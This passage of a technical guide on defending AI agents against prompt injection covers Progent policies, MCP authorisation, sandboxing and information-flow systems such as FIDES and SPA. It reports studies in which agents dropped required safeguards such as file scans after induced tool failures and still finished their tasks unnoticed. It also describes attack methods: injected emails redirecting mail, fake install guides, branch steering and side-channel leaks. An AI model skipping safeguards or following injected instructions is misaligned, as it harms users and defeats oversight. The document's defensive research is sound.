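| Searches for the email | A request to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack | Also allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
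| Looks up the Slack details | The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing, applied at once |
| Reads the 20 latest emails | An injection telling it to forward the inbox to an outsider | None, or a proposal to allow sending mail | The proposal would be an expansion, so the approver can refuse it |

If the agent follows the injected instruction and calls the mail tool, Progent finds no rule that allows the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

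The solver cannot distinguish Alice's legitimate request from the attacker's, since both arrived by email and asked for more tools. It only ensures that whoever approves expansions has to decide. The details of each approval also matter, because the first expansion allowed Slack messages to anyone, and the agent could have messaged a stranger until the next change limited the recipient.

### What Progent achieved in tests

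Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. They used GPT-4o, an old model, to run the agent and to draft the policies, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Test | Who handled expansions | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
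| AgentDojo | Nobody; the first policy never changed | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | A careful human reviewer | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | Approved automatically | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB | Approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB | Nobody; people wrote the rules by hand | 70.3% | 0% |

The first policy accounts for most of the reduction, probably because AgentDojo's explicit requests let a model predict which tools it will need. Progent also kept the agents' utility about the same on both tests. A simpler defence removed whole tools without checking their arguments, so it had to either block all mail or allow mail to anyone. It reduced utility more than Progent did and let more attacks through.

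The researchers used automatic approval to represent a user who agrees to everything. The solver's verdict then has no effect, because Progent accepts both expansions and narrowings. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore depends on the drafting model rarely proposing what an attacker wanted. Three attacks tailored to Progent, including one that told the drafting model to allow every tool, raised the rate only marginally. But persistent attackers have beaten many other models that judge text, so a company should not approve expansions automatically for payments.

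Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. This suggests that asking a person to approve each expansion would be practical, though a user who gets used to approving requests may stop reading them. The figure is a share of updates, so it doesn't measure how many tasks would need approval. Open-ended work like Alice's to-do list would probably need more approvals than AgentDojo's tasks.

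Progent is difficult to compare with its rivals because these systems lack shared formal definitions of what they protect. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, give the example of Progent and Conseca, which both use policies to control agents but construct those policies differently.

### Harm through permitted calls

Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, a seller might trick an agent into choosing its product from several valid options. Two of AgentDojo's travel attacks similarly steer the agent to a different hotel, and Shi and colleagues left them out of their tests. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers thought even a person would struggle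 to tell these tools apart without knowing which to trust.

An attacker may not need to give the model any instruction. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide, follows it and installs malicious software. Running installation commands is part of the task, so a rule that allows the task would probably allow the attack. For the office assistant, the equivalent is a convincing false invoice.

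Free text is another gap, because a rule can limit who receives a message but can't easily check its content. In the Slack example, an injected email could put a false claim in the summary. Progent also doesn't stop a misleading answer from reaching the user's screen.

The way a developer installs Progent affects which tools it covers. In proxy mode, it sits between an existing agent and its outside tools, without changes to the agent's code, but tools built into the agent can bypass it. Adding Progent to the agent's own code takes a few lines and covers those tools as well.

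### A sample policy for the office assistant

The sample below uses Progent's approach. The company writes the fixed rules, which apply to every request, and a model drafts the others from what the user asked. The text after each arrow is the fallback.

```
FIXED RULES
forbid pay_supplier when amount > 500                  -> ask the user
forbid fetch_page   when not (site in APPROVED_SITES)  -> return an error
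forbid run_command                                     -> stop the task

REQUEST: "Pay this month's printer invoice and let Dana know"
allow read_mail     when sender == "billing@printers.example"
allow pay_supplier  when supplier == "printers"
allow send_mail     when to == "dana@company.example"
                    and cc.length == 0
                    and attachments.length == 0

REQUEST: "Summarise this morning's mail"
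allow read_mail     when date == TODAY

ANY OTHER CALL      -> return an error
```

The payment tool takes the supplier's name and an amount, but not an account number, which the application looks up in the company's own list. In the usual invoice fraud, a message gives new bank details, but the model has no way to pass them to this tool. Redesigning a tool this way is often simpler than writing rules for a general one, and there is less to get wrong.

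The rule for the mail tool has to cover every argument that could affect where data is sent. If it checked only the main recipient, an injected instruction could CC an outsider. While the assistant summarises the morning's mail, it can't send mail to anyone, so an injection in that mail can change only the summary.

The invoice request is more vulnerable. An attacker who broke into the supplier's mail account could change what the assistant tells Dana or inflate the bill to as much as £500, although the money would still go to the real supplier. They could also make the assistant pay several times, because Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of a single call, and ten payments of £490 would each pass. The payment service should keep a running total and reject an invoice number it has already paid.

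Progent applies fixed rules first, and a request's own policy cannot override them, so a fixed rule that allows something needs particular care. In the AgentDojo tests, fixed rules allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every request. The office assistant should not have a fixed rule that allows reading the mailbox or staff records, because it could then read them even while looking up train times.

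### Whose authority the agent uses

The service behind each tool decides what to allow based on the credentials it receives. These are often the user's, so the office assistant logs in as her and can reach whatever she can. It can also use a service account, which belongs to the software and usually needs enough access to serve every employee. Kim and colleagues found that current agents by default act with full access to all their tools and data, even when an attacker may be controlling them.

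A service account can turn the assistant into a confused deputy. Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to see the salary file asks the assistant for its contents. If the file server receives only the assistant's credentials, which can open every file, it returns the salaries. *Why MCP security is different* points out that the Model Context Protocol doesn't inherently pass the user's identity to a tool's server, so a server with broad rights can act for someone it can't identify.

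Using the employee's own credentials prevents that leak. But an injection can then make the assistant use any of her access rights, and the assistant's actions look like hers in the logs. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that many agents inherit human or system credentials, which makes their actions hard to attribute.

A better arrangement is a credential that identifies both the user and the assistant and allows only what both may do. The file server would refuse to open the salary file for an employee who has no right to it. It would also refuse to delete her own files through the assistant if the company had given the assistant read-only access. Jobs that run overnight have no user present, so each should have its own service account with access only to what it uses.

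The credential is usually an access token, which the application presents with each request. Under OAuth, the common standard for delegating access, a token has scopes, which define what its holder may do, and normally an expiry time. A short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the token from a log, but it does little against prompt injection, because the application makes the injected call while the token is still valid. Narrow scopes help in both cases, because a token that only permits reading mail cannot be used to send it, even if the policy check fails.

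### The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's development kits have over 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's latest revision, dated July 28, 2026, tightened its authorisation rules, but a reviewer should not assume that a given tool follows them, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. The rules cover servers that the application reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges data directly with the application takes its credentials from that computer's settings instead.

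Where a server does use authorisation, an application connects as follows:

1. The application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates where to get a token and, ideally, which scopes the request needs.
2. The application sends the user to an authorisation server, naming the MCP server it wants to use. The user approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for that MCP server.
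4. The application repeats its request with the token. The MCP server has to check that the token was meant for it.

This last check keeps one compromised tool from endangering the others. If the office assistant's calendar server accepted tokens meant for the mail server, anyone who stole a mail token could use it on the calendar too. MCP also forbids servers to pass a token along. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to get a separate token for it. Otherwise, the other service's logs could attribute the request to the wrong party, and an attacker with a stolen token could use the server as a relay. The same document recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them. The July revision also ties an application's own credentials to the authorisation server that issued them and forbids reusing them with a different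 one (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy problem that can occur when an MCP server connects many applications to one outside service under a single identity. After a user approves one application, the outside service may record her consent as covering the whole server, so a malicious application could get access without asking her. The server has to keep its own record of which applications each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service.

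MCP's approach to scopes fits least privilege less well over time because permissions accumulate. An application should start with a minimal set of scopes and request more when a server refuses a call for lack of permission. It then asks for the new scopes together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation links this rule to agents' long tasks, which may require more privileges as new information arrives. If the office assistant needs to send mail once on Monday, its token may still allow that on Friday, when it is only summarising. A company can avoid this by discarding the token at the end of each task and starting again from the minimal set.

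The starting set of scopes may not be minimal either. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the application asks for every scope the server lists. MCP's guidance warns server developers against listing all possible scopes, using a single scope for full access, or treating a token's scopes as sufficient authorisation. A scope might permit payments in general, but a further rule must determine which supplier the assistant may pay and how much.

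### Sandboxes and limits on outbound traffic

A policy check is of little use for a tool that runs code. The check would have to predict from the program's text what the program will do, and once the program starts, it can open files and connections without making another tool call. A sandbox limits what the program can do while it runs. If the office assistant uses code to total a spreadsheet, the sandbox should contain that spreadsheet and nothing else of value, such as a mailbox token or the user's other files. It needs no network connection.

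MCP servers that run on the user's own computer also need restricted access. By default, they run with the same rights as the application that starts them, so a malicious one could read the user's private files. MCP's guidance recommends running them in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network, and letting the user grant access to a particular folder when necessary. An application that offers one-click installation of these servers must first show the user the exact command it will run.

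Tools that do need the internet should reach it through an egress proxy, a program that relays outbound requests and refuses those to destinations the company hasn't approved. It works on the connection itself, so it also covers requests that never went through the policy check. MCP's guidance suggests such a proxy for applications that run on a server, mainly to stop a malicious tool from directing them to the company's internal systems. Some of its advice applies equally well to the office assistant's web tool:

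- Block private network addresses, including the one from which a cloud computer can fetch its own credentials.
- Use existing software to recognise those addresses, because attackers can write them in forms that home-made checks miss.
- Check the destination again after every redirect, since an approved page may forward the request elsewhere.
- Connect to the same numerical address that passed the check, because a domain's owner can change where its name leads between the check and the connection.

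The company also has to keep expired domains off its list of approved destinations. Salesforce's list contained one. Sites that let anyone upload files are also poor choices for the list, because an attacker can collect data there without owning the site. The proxy should look up domain names itself, so that a sandboxed program can't send data out in the lookup.

### Less secure paths after a failed step

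When a tool fails, agents are good at finding another way to do the task, but that way may skip a safeguard. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested this with seven models on tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying a database. Each task required a safeguard, such as scanning a file before uploading it. In some runs, the researchers made the service that provided the safeguard fail temporarily.

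Agents dropped the safeguard in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) after failures aimed at it, compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) after random failures. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

An attacker could cause such a failure without writing any text for the model to read, for example by using up a request quota that the assistant's scanning service shares with another application. Input filters and routing would not help, because there is no injected instruction to catch or divert.

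Even when nothing failed, the agents went without a required safeguard in 33.5% of runs. Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek Flash kept its safeguards in all 36 runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the outset in 25 of 36. Most of the models are old or small, and the rates for current leading models may be lower. In a further experiment, agents went ahead in 68 runs even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the safeguard was missing.

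Ma and colleagues then enforced the requirement outside the model with ARGUS, a system that checks immediately before an action whether the action's safeguard is in place. For an upload, ARGUS requires proof that a scan covered this version of the file and that the user may send it to this destination. If the file has changed since the scan, the proof is no longer valid. The agent may use a different scanner, but it can't skip the scan. In 576 runs with this kind of check, no action went ahead without its safeguard. In the 288 runs without the check, this happened 97 times.

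When the safeguard service failed, agents using GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the system only refused unsafe actions, but 21 of 33 if it also told them which requirements were missing and how they could still meet them. Progent's default error message suggests that the agent "try other tools or arguments". Following that suggestion is safe only if every other permitted call has its own safeguards.

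For the office assistant, the most likely failure of this kind is that the company's supplier list is unavailable when an invoice is due. A general payment tool would let the model use the account number in the email instead. The sample policy's tool doesn't allow this, but its developer must still make it refuse the payment when the lookup fails, rather than use an old copy of the list or accept a number from the model. The error message could then include an instruction for the assistant to save the payment as a draft for the user to release later. If the policy check stops working, the application should refuse every call until the check is running again.

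## Labelling data by source and permitted readers

A policy check can confirm that a message is going to Dana, but it cannot determine whether the text came from a public price list or the salary file, or whether a stranger's email prompted the message. Information-flow control tracks both. The application labels each piece of data, updates the label as the data moves and mixes with other data, and checks it before every tool call. Dorothy Denning published the standard mathematical form of this idea in 1976.

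### Combining labels

A label has two parts. The trust label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written or altered the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The reader set lists the people who may see it. When the application combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lower trust and keeps only the readers the two have in common. Writing trusted as 1 and untrusted as 0, the rule for trust t and readers R is

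(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂).

Suppose Ann asks the office assistant to summarise two shared files. Ann, Bo and Cy may read the first, but only Ann and Bo may read the second. The summary may go only to people who may read both files, so the assistant may send it to Bo but not to Cy. This applies even if every sentence in the summary came from the first file, because the application has no record of which file the model drew on.

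Suppose Ann asks for a payment, and the model has read her request (trust 1), the company's supplier list (1) and one email from outside (0). The minimum is 0, so a rule requiring trust 1 for payments blocks the call. Adding more messages from colleagues would not raise the minimum.

The table shows one conversation as the assistant reads more. The outside email was addressed only to Ann, so its permitted readers are Ann and its sender.

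| What the model has read | Trust | Readers | What the labels still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's request and the file all three may read | 1 | Ann, Bo, Cy | Payments, and mail to Bo or Cy |
| Also the file for Ann and Bo | 1 | Ann, Bo | Payments, and mail to Bo |
| Also the outside email | 0 | Ann | An answer on Ann's screen |

Labels only become more restrictive under these rules, so useful systems also need deliberate exceptions. Endorsement raises the trust level of some data, and declassification adds permitted readers.

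### How FIDES tracks and checks labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft to apply these rules to an agent. Microsoft released a version for developers in May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

FIDES labels data when a tool returns it, field by field if necessary. For example, it can label an email's server timestamp as trusted and the body as untrusted. The conversation takes the combined label of everything in it, and the model's next output inherits that label. A tool call gets one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument. Its result takes the combined label of the decision, the arguments and any stored data the tool read.

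Before each call, FIDES can apply two policies:

- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the decision and the arguments are all trusted.
- **Permitted readers.** A call that sends data goes ahead only if every recipient is in the data's reader set.

Under the permitted-readers policy, an injection can still trigger a message, but the message can't carry data to anyone who isn't permitted to see it. The trusted-action policy doesn't check who may read the data. It would let the assistant send Bo's file to Cy, but only if no untrusted text had influenced the call, in which case Ann presumably meant to send it.

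An ordinary agent with these checks would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened an outside email. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, an idea it takes from the dual model pattern. It hides a field only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the model still sees the trusted parts of each result. If Ann asks for a summary of her three latest emails to go to Bo, the steps are as follows:

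1. The model calls the mail tool. FIDES puts the email bodies in variables, and the conversation stays trusted.
2. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise those variables. The summary goes into a new variable, which is untrusted and has only the readers common to all three emails.
3. The model proposes sending the new variable to Bo. It chose the action and the recipient while the conversation was trusted, and only the message body is untrusted.

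Whether this last call goes ahead depends on the developer's settings. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let mail go out if either the decision to send it was trusted, or all its recipients were permitted readers and it contained no untrusted link. Ann's request would therefore be enough to let Bo read a summary of mail addressed only to her. A stricter company could require both conditions, which would stop the summary from being sent to Bo.

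The main model can also open a variable and read it, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. A constrained answer, as in the dual model pattern, exposes the main model to less of the variable's content. If Ann wants a calendar entry when any of the three emails contains a meeting request, the main model reads only a yes or no from the quarantined model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

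FIDES records the type of each answer in its label because some types can carry more information than others. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice from eight options carries three, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then allow the model to act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text. The sender of a hostile email could still cause a false calendar entry by influencing that yes or no. Ten yes-or-no answers together allow 1,024 combinations, so a developer should limit the number of answers the model can read as well as their type.

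### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data is. Forwarding three emails to Bo is data-independent, and so is summarising them for him, although the summary needs a quarantined model. Creating a calendar entry only if someone asked for a meeting is data-dependent, because the model needs information from the emails before it can choose the next step.

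This distinction predicts fairly well how much labels will limit an agent. An agent can complete a data-independent task without opening a variable, but a data-dependent task requires a constrained answer, an endorsement or a policy that tolerates untrusted influence. Some requests don't fit any of these. If Ann asks the assistant to follow the instructions in an attached file, opening the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the trusted-action policy then blocks any payment the file calls for.

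Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data-dependent. The 20 are concentrated in banking and Slack, where they make up more than two-fifths of the tasks. Xiang and colleagues counted only six tasks that need a change of plan, probably because a plan can include branches for expected outcomes.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They ran fixed attacks against the agents that used GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, the researchers counted no successes against either. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers excluded calls the policy had stopped, harmless actions it deliberately allowed and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer.

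Labels stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent, so the advantage of FIDES is that it can complete more tasks. The table shows the share of user tasks completed with o1 when there was no attack.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
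| Slack | 43% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Banking | 44% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Average of the four | 25% | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

FIDES lost little in the workspace environment and a great deal in banking. It outperformed the ordinary agent with checks except in travel, where the policies let many tools run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data gained nothing. With GPT-4o, FIDES averaged only 50.0%, and the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Both models tested are old, and a current one would probably lose less.

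In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o looked at the trusted dates and amounts, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the untrusted descriptions. The agent violated no policy, but it ignored most of the evidence it was supposed to weigh.

In the tests, the policy for sending money checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments, so an invoice could supply a false account number for a payment Ann had asked for. The office assistant should check the account number's label too. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the tested version because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

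### Counting approvals

When a label check blocks a legitimate call, the application can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests made label-based defences look worse than they are. Those tests compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking. Products without labels, such as GitHub Copilot, already ask the user to approve most calls that change something. It would be fairer to compare how many approvals each design needs.

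For each successful run without an attack, Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed the policy and would have needed approval. They also measured the share of tasks an agent completed with at most k approvals. They built their own agent, Prudentia, on FIDES. Prudentia gives the model the policies and the conversation's label, and prompts it to justify opening a variable and list the calls it will make afterwards.

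Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data before the model reads it. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. The user would have to approve all ten calls if the model opened the email without her endorsement, but endorsing it first keeps the conversation trusted, so she approves only once.

The table shows the results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo. The last column divides the total number of approvals by the number of completed tasks.

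| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | Total approvals | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 | 0.58 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 | 0.54 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 | 0.09 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed. Without any approvals, it completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. This is the best evidence so far that labels need not make an agent much less useful, but the result depends on a strong model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approvals. It also cost more to run, at about 3.9 cents per workspace task with GPT-4o, compared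 with 1.0 cent for the ordinary agent with label checks.

On WASP, a test of browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. But every user task was to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

These counts assume that the user makes the right approval decisions. Endorsement relies on that assumption more than approving individual calls does. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list and Ann overlooks it, her endorsement covers that item too. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer declassification in the same way. They preferred to ask the user about each call, because whether someone should see private data depends so much on the situation.

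### Labels that last across requests

An application loses the benefit of labels if it discards them at the end of a request. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep the details. On Tuesday she tells it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent stored the details without a label, a false account number from the invoice would now look like the agent's own record.

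SPA stores each result with its label. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of the stored invoice, such as its format and why the agent fetched it. The model writes a complete plan, including a step that retrieves the invoice, and ordinary code works out the label of every value in the plan before anything runs. The retrieved invoice keeps its untrusted label from Monday. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the model revise it.

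SPA is stricter than FIDES in two ways. It labels decisions within the plan as well as data, so if the plan is to pay an invoice only when it contains the word "urgent", everything inside that branch becomes untrusted. The quarantined model also can never raise trust, so even a yes or no drawn from a stranger's email remains as untrusted as the email.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's user tasks into sequences of two to five requests, a version they call AgentDojo-MQ. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

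| Test | Tasks completed, label checks off | Label checks on | Attack success, checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On AgentDojo, the label checks stopped the last four successful attacks out of 949 and lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The benchmark measures this loss much better than it measures the benefit of labels, because keeping tool results from the planning model had already defeated nearly all the fixed attacks, and few of those attacks tried to plant a value for a later request. Even when Girrens and Wang turned the checks off and showed stored values to the planning model, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that their attack set barely covers such delayed attacks.

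SPA rejected about 53% of plans on AgentDojo, usually because they passed an untrusted result to a tool requiring trusted input. These rejections caused most of its performance loss. FIDES's tests ignored argument labels, which probably explains much of the difference between the two systems' losses. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate trust requirement for each argument.

### Labels that are wrong at the source

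Every guarantee in this approach assumes that data was labelled correctly when it entered the application. The FIDES tests could not check this assumption, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and a company does not know in advance which fields attacks will use.

It is easy to get either part of the label wrong. If the assistant trusts all mail from colleagues, a stranger's text becomes trusted when Bo forwards it. If it treats an email's sender and recipients as the permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues did, it will wrongly refuse someone Ann has since shared the message with. If somebody once created a public link to a shared file, the file may be open to far more people than the company's records show. The rules for what each tool requires can also be wrong, and Girrens and Wang note that an incorrect policy can block safe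 work or let unsafe work through.

A cautious default is to treat data of unknown origin as untrusted and readable only by the current user. For other data, the application should copy the list of permitted readers from the system that already enforces it, such as the file server. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework describes a label that ties data to a particular user's identity, which suits private mailboxes.

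Better evidence of origin can justify more trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests accepting signed technical documentation or code changes from an authenticated maintainer under narrower restrictions. Mail servers can similarly verify the domain a message came from. Neither check helps if an attacker has taken over the account. Costa and colleagues mention promoting a document to trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. Promoting documents this way for payments would bring back the weaknesses of filters.

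A correct source label isn't enough to decide whether the assistant should follow an instruction. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that the decision also depends on the task, whether the action serves it and who may see the data involved. Deleting a file might be legitimate cleanup in one task and sabotage in another. They add that a defence has to infer which input caused an action, because the model doesn't provide this information. Labels avoid that inference by treating everything the model has read as a possible cause, which is safe but leads to the next problem.

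### When everything becomes untrusted

Label creep is the gradual spread of restrictive labels until the agent can do very little. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for relaxing labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. In 140 test scenarios where the labelled data had not influenced the outcome, FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 and the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, in one.

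Dividing the work among several agents limits the spread of restrictions to some extent, since each agent has its own conversation and label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, made some of the calls sensitive and counted how many calls ended up restricted. With five agents and four sensitive calls, passing all information through a central agent restricted about 5 percentage points more calls than connecting the agents directly. Adding agents reduced the share of restricted calls, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents.

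Direct connections also add work, because the company has to monitor each one. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, and twenty have 190. No arrangement prevented label creep altogether, which was expected because the simulation had no way to relax a label. Still, the result suggests that a company shouldn't rely on rearranging agents to solve the problem. For the office assistant, a separate payment agent that never reads mail would be a sensible start.

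*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) isolates smaller pieces of work. An agent can hand an untrusted web page to a subagent, whose label drops when it reads the page. The subagent returns its result in a labelled container that the main agent can pass on without opening. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent can still use tools if its lowered label permits the call.

Another response is to find out which inputs the model used. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 families of repositories and found that between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool estimates which ones by examining attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention alone isn't enough, because a model can attend to text without using it, and text that receives little attention can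 still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples and sets its threshold so that it misses a chosen share of the inputs that mattered.

With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them, and no attack call got past the trust policy. If about 87% of inputs affect the output, their labels have to stay, which limits the possible gain. Sightline can correct over-labelling, but it cannot make a conversation trusted when the model has used a stranger's email. The 1% figure is an average that holds when new calls resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker can choose unusual text, so keeping every label would be safer for payments.

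### Leaks through choices and errors

Labels follow data into the arguments of a tool call, but an observer can also learn something from which call the agent makes. Suppose a plan fetches one web page if a confidential figure is above a threshold and a different page if it is below. Neither address contains the figure, but the owner of the two pages learns whether the figure is above or below the threshold.

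Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not prevent such leaks. They prove a more limited property, explicit secrecy, which rules out unauthorised direct flows of data. Preventing indirect flows too would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible call after the agent had read anything secret. The proof also does not cover timing or the size of network messages. Indirect influence can also escape tracking when the concern is trust rather than secrecy. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected the outcome only through control flow, and NeuroTaint missed three.

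Errors can leak information in the same way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if an operation fails only when a secret meets some condition, each run reveals one bit to anyone who can see whether it failed. Fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify a four-digit code, since 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. Peters-Gill and colleagues report two related gaps in CaMeL. Its interpreter can leave a variable marked trusted even when an untrusted condition determined its value, and its practice of retrying after a policy failure can reveal information over repeated attempts.

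*Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends three repairs: returning success and failure in the same format, handling both along the same path, and padding sensitive operations so that they always take the same time. SPA's labels on branches cover decisions within a plan. Because SPA checks the plan using only labels, before it reads any of the data, a rejection should also reveal little about what the data contains. A tool that fails during execution can still reveal something about it.

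For the office assistant, these leaks seem less urgent than an email that directly asks for a file. The attacker has to get the right question into the plan and observe the outcome, and learns very little each time. The leaks matter more for short secrets and for jobs that an outsider can trigger repeatedly. Limiting which web addresses the assistant may contact removes most of the places where an outsider could observe the outcome.

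Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the same click can open a menu or release a payment, so it is hard to write a policy for the tool. A manipulated screen can also still cause branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which restricts branch decisions and the details of each action and enforces these limits on the resulting network requests and MCP calls. The paper leaves the broader effects of a permitted action as an open problem.

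### Text that misleads the user

In one of AgentDojo's travel attacks, the attacker only wants the agent to recommend a particular place to the user. FIDES doesn't block it, because no tool call follows and nobody receives data they shouldn't. A malicious email could similarly make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and Ann would think she had no important mail.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that four independently designed systems, including FIDES and CaMeL, left much the same few cases unresolved. In one, the user asks the agent to pay the account named in a document, and that account is the attacker's. In another, the agent quotes hotel reviews that contain the attacker's text. The paper describes these cases as the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. That seems right, since labels record where text came from but don't show whether it is true.

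Labels can still help the user judge untrusted text. FIDES keeps the untrusted label on the text through to the final answer, so the application can mark the passage on screen and name its source. SPA can go further and replace untrusted passages with a notice that it has removed them. That setting would be reasonable for an answer about which account to pay, but it would remove almost everything from a summary of the morning's mail.

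## Keeping users' and customers' documents apart in retrieval

Reader labels limit where data can go once the assistant has read it. When many people use the same assistant, the application also has to control which documents each person's request can bring into the context window. Suppose the developer of the office assistant sells it to several companies, and everyone in a company searches the same collection of files. Bo should not get answers drawn from another company's contracts, or from his own company's salary file.

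### How similarity search ignores permissions

To prepare for retrieval, the application splits each file into passages and runs them through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The application stores these vectors in an index. When Bo asks a question, the application turns it into a vector q and scores it against the vector d of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

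cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The search returns the passages with the highest scores, often five or ten of them.

Nothing in the score depends on who is asking. If Bo asks how much pay will rise next year, the best match is probably the personnel department's pay plan, which he may not read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. For a user u, they require every retrieved document d to meet two conditions,

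relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is a minimum score and P is the access policy.

One experiment used three simulated departments with 100 documents each. Users from one department asked 300 questions about another department's documents. Without an access check, the search returned at least one forbidden passage for 98% to 100% of the questions, but it returned none when the check was in place. The check added about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the user's identity, to requests that took several seconds.

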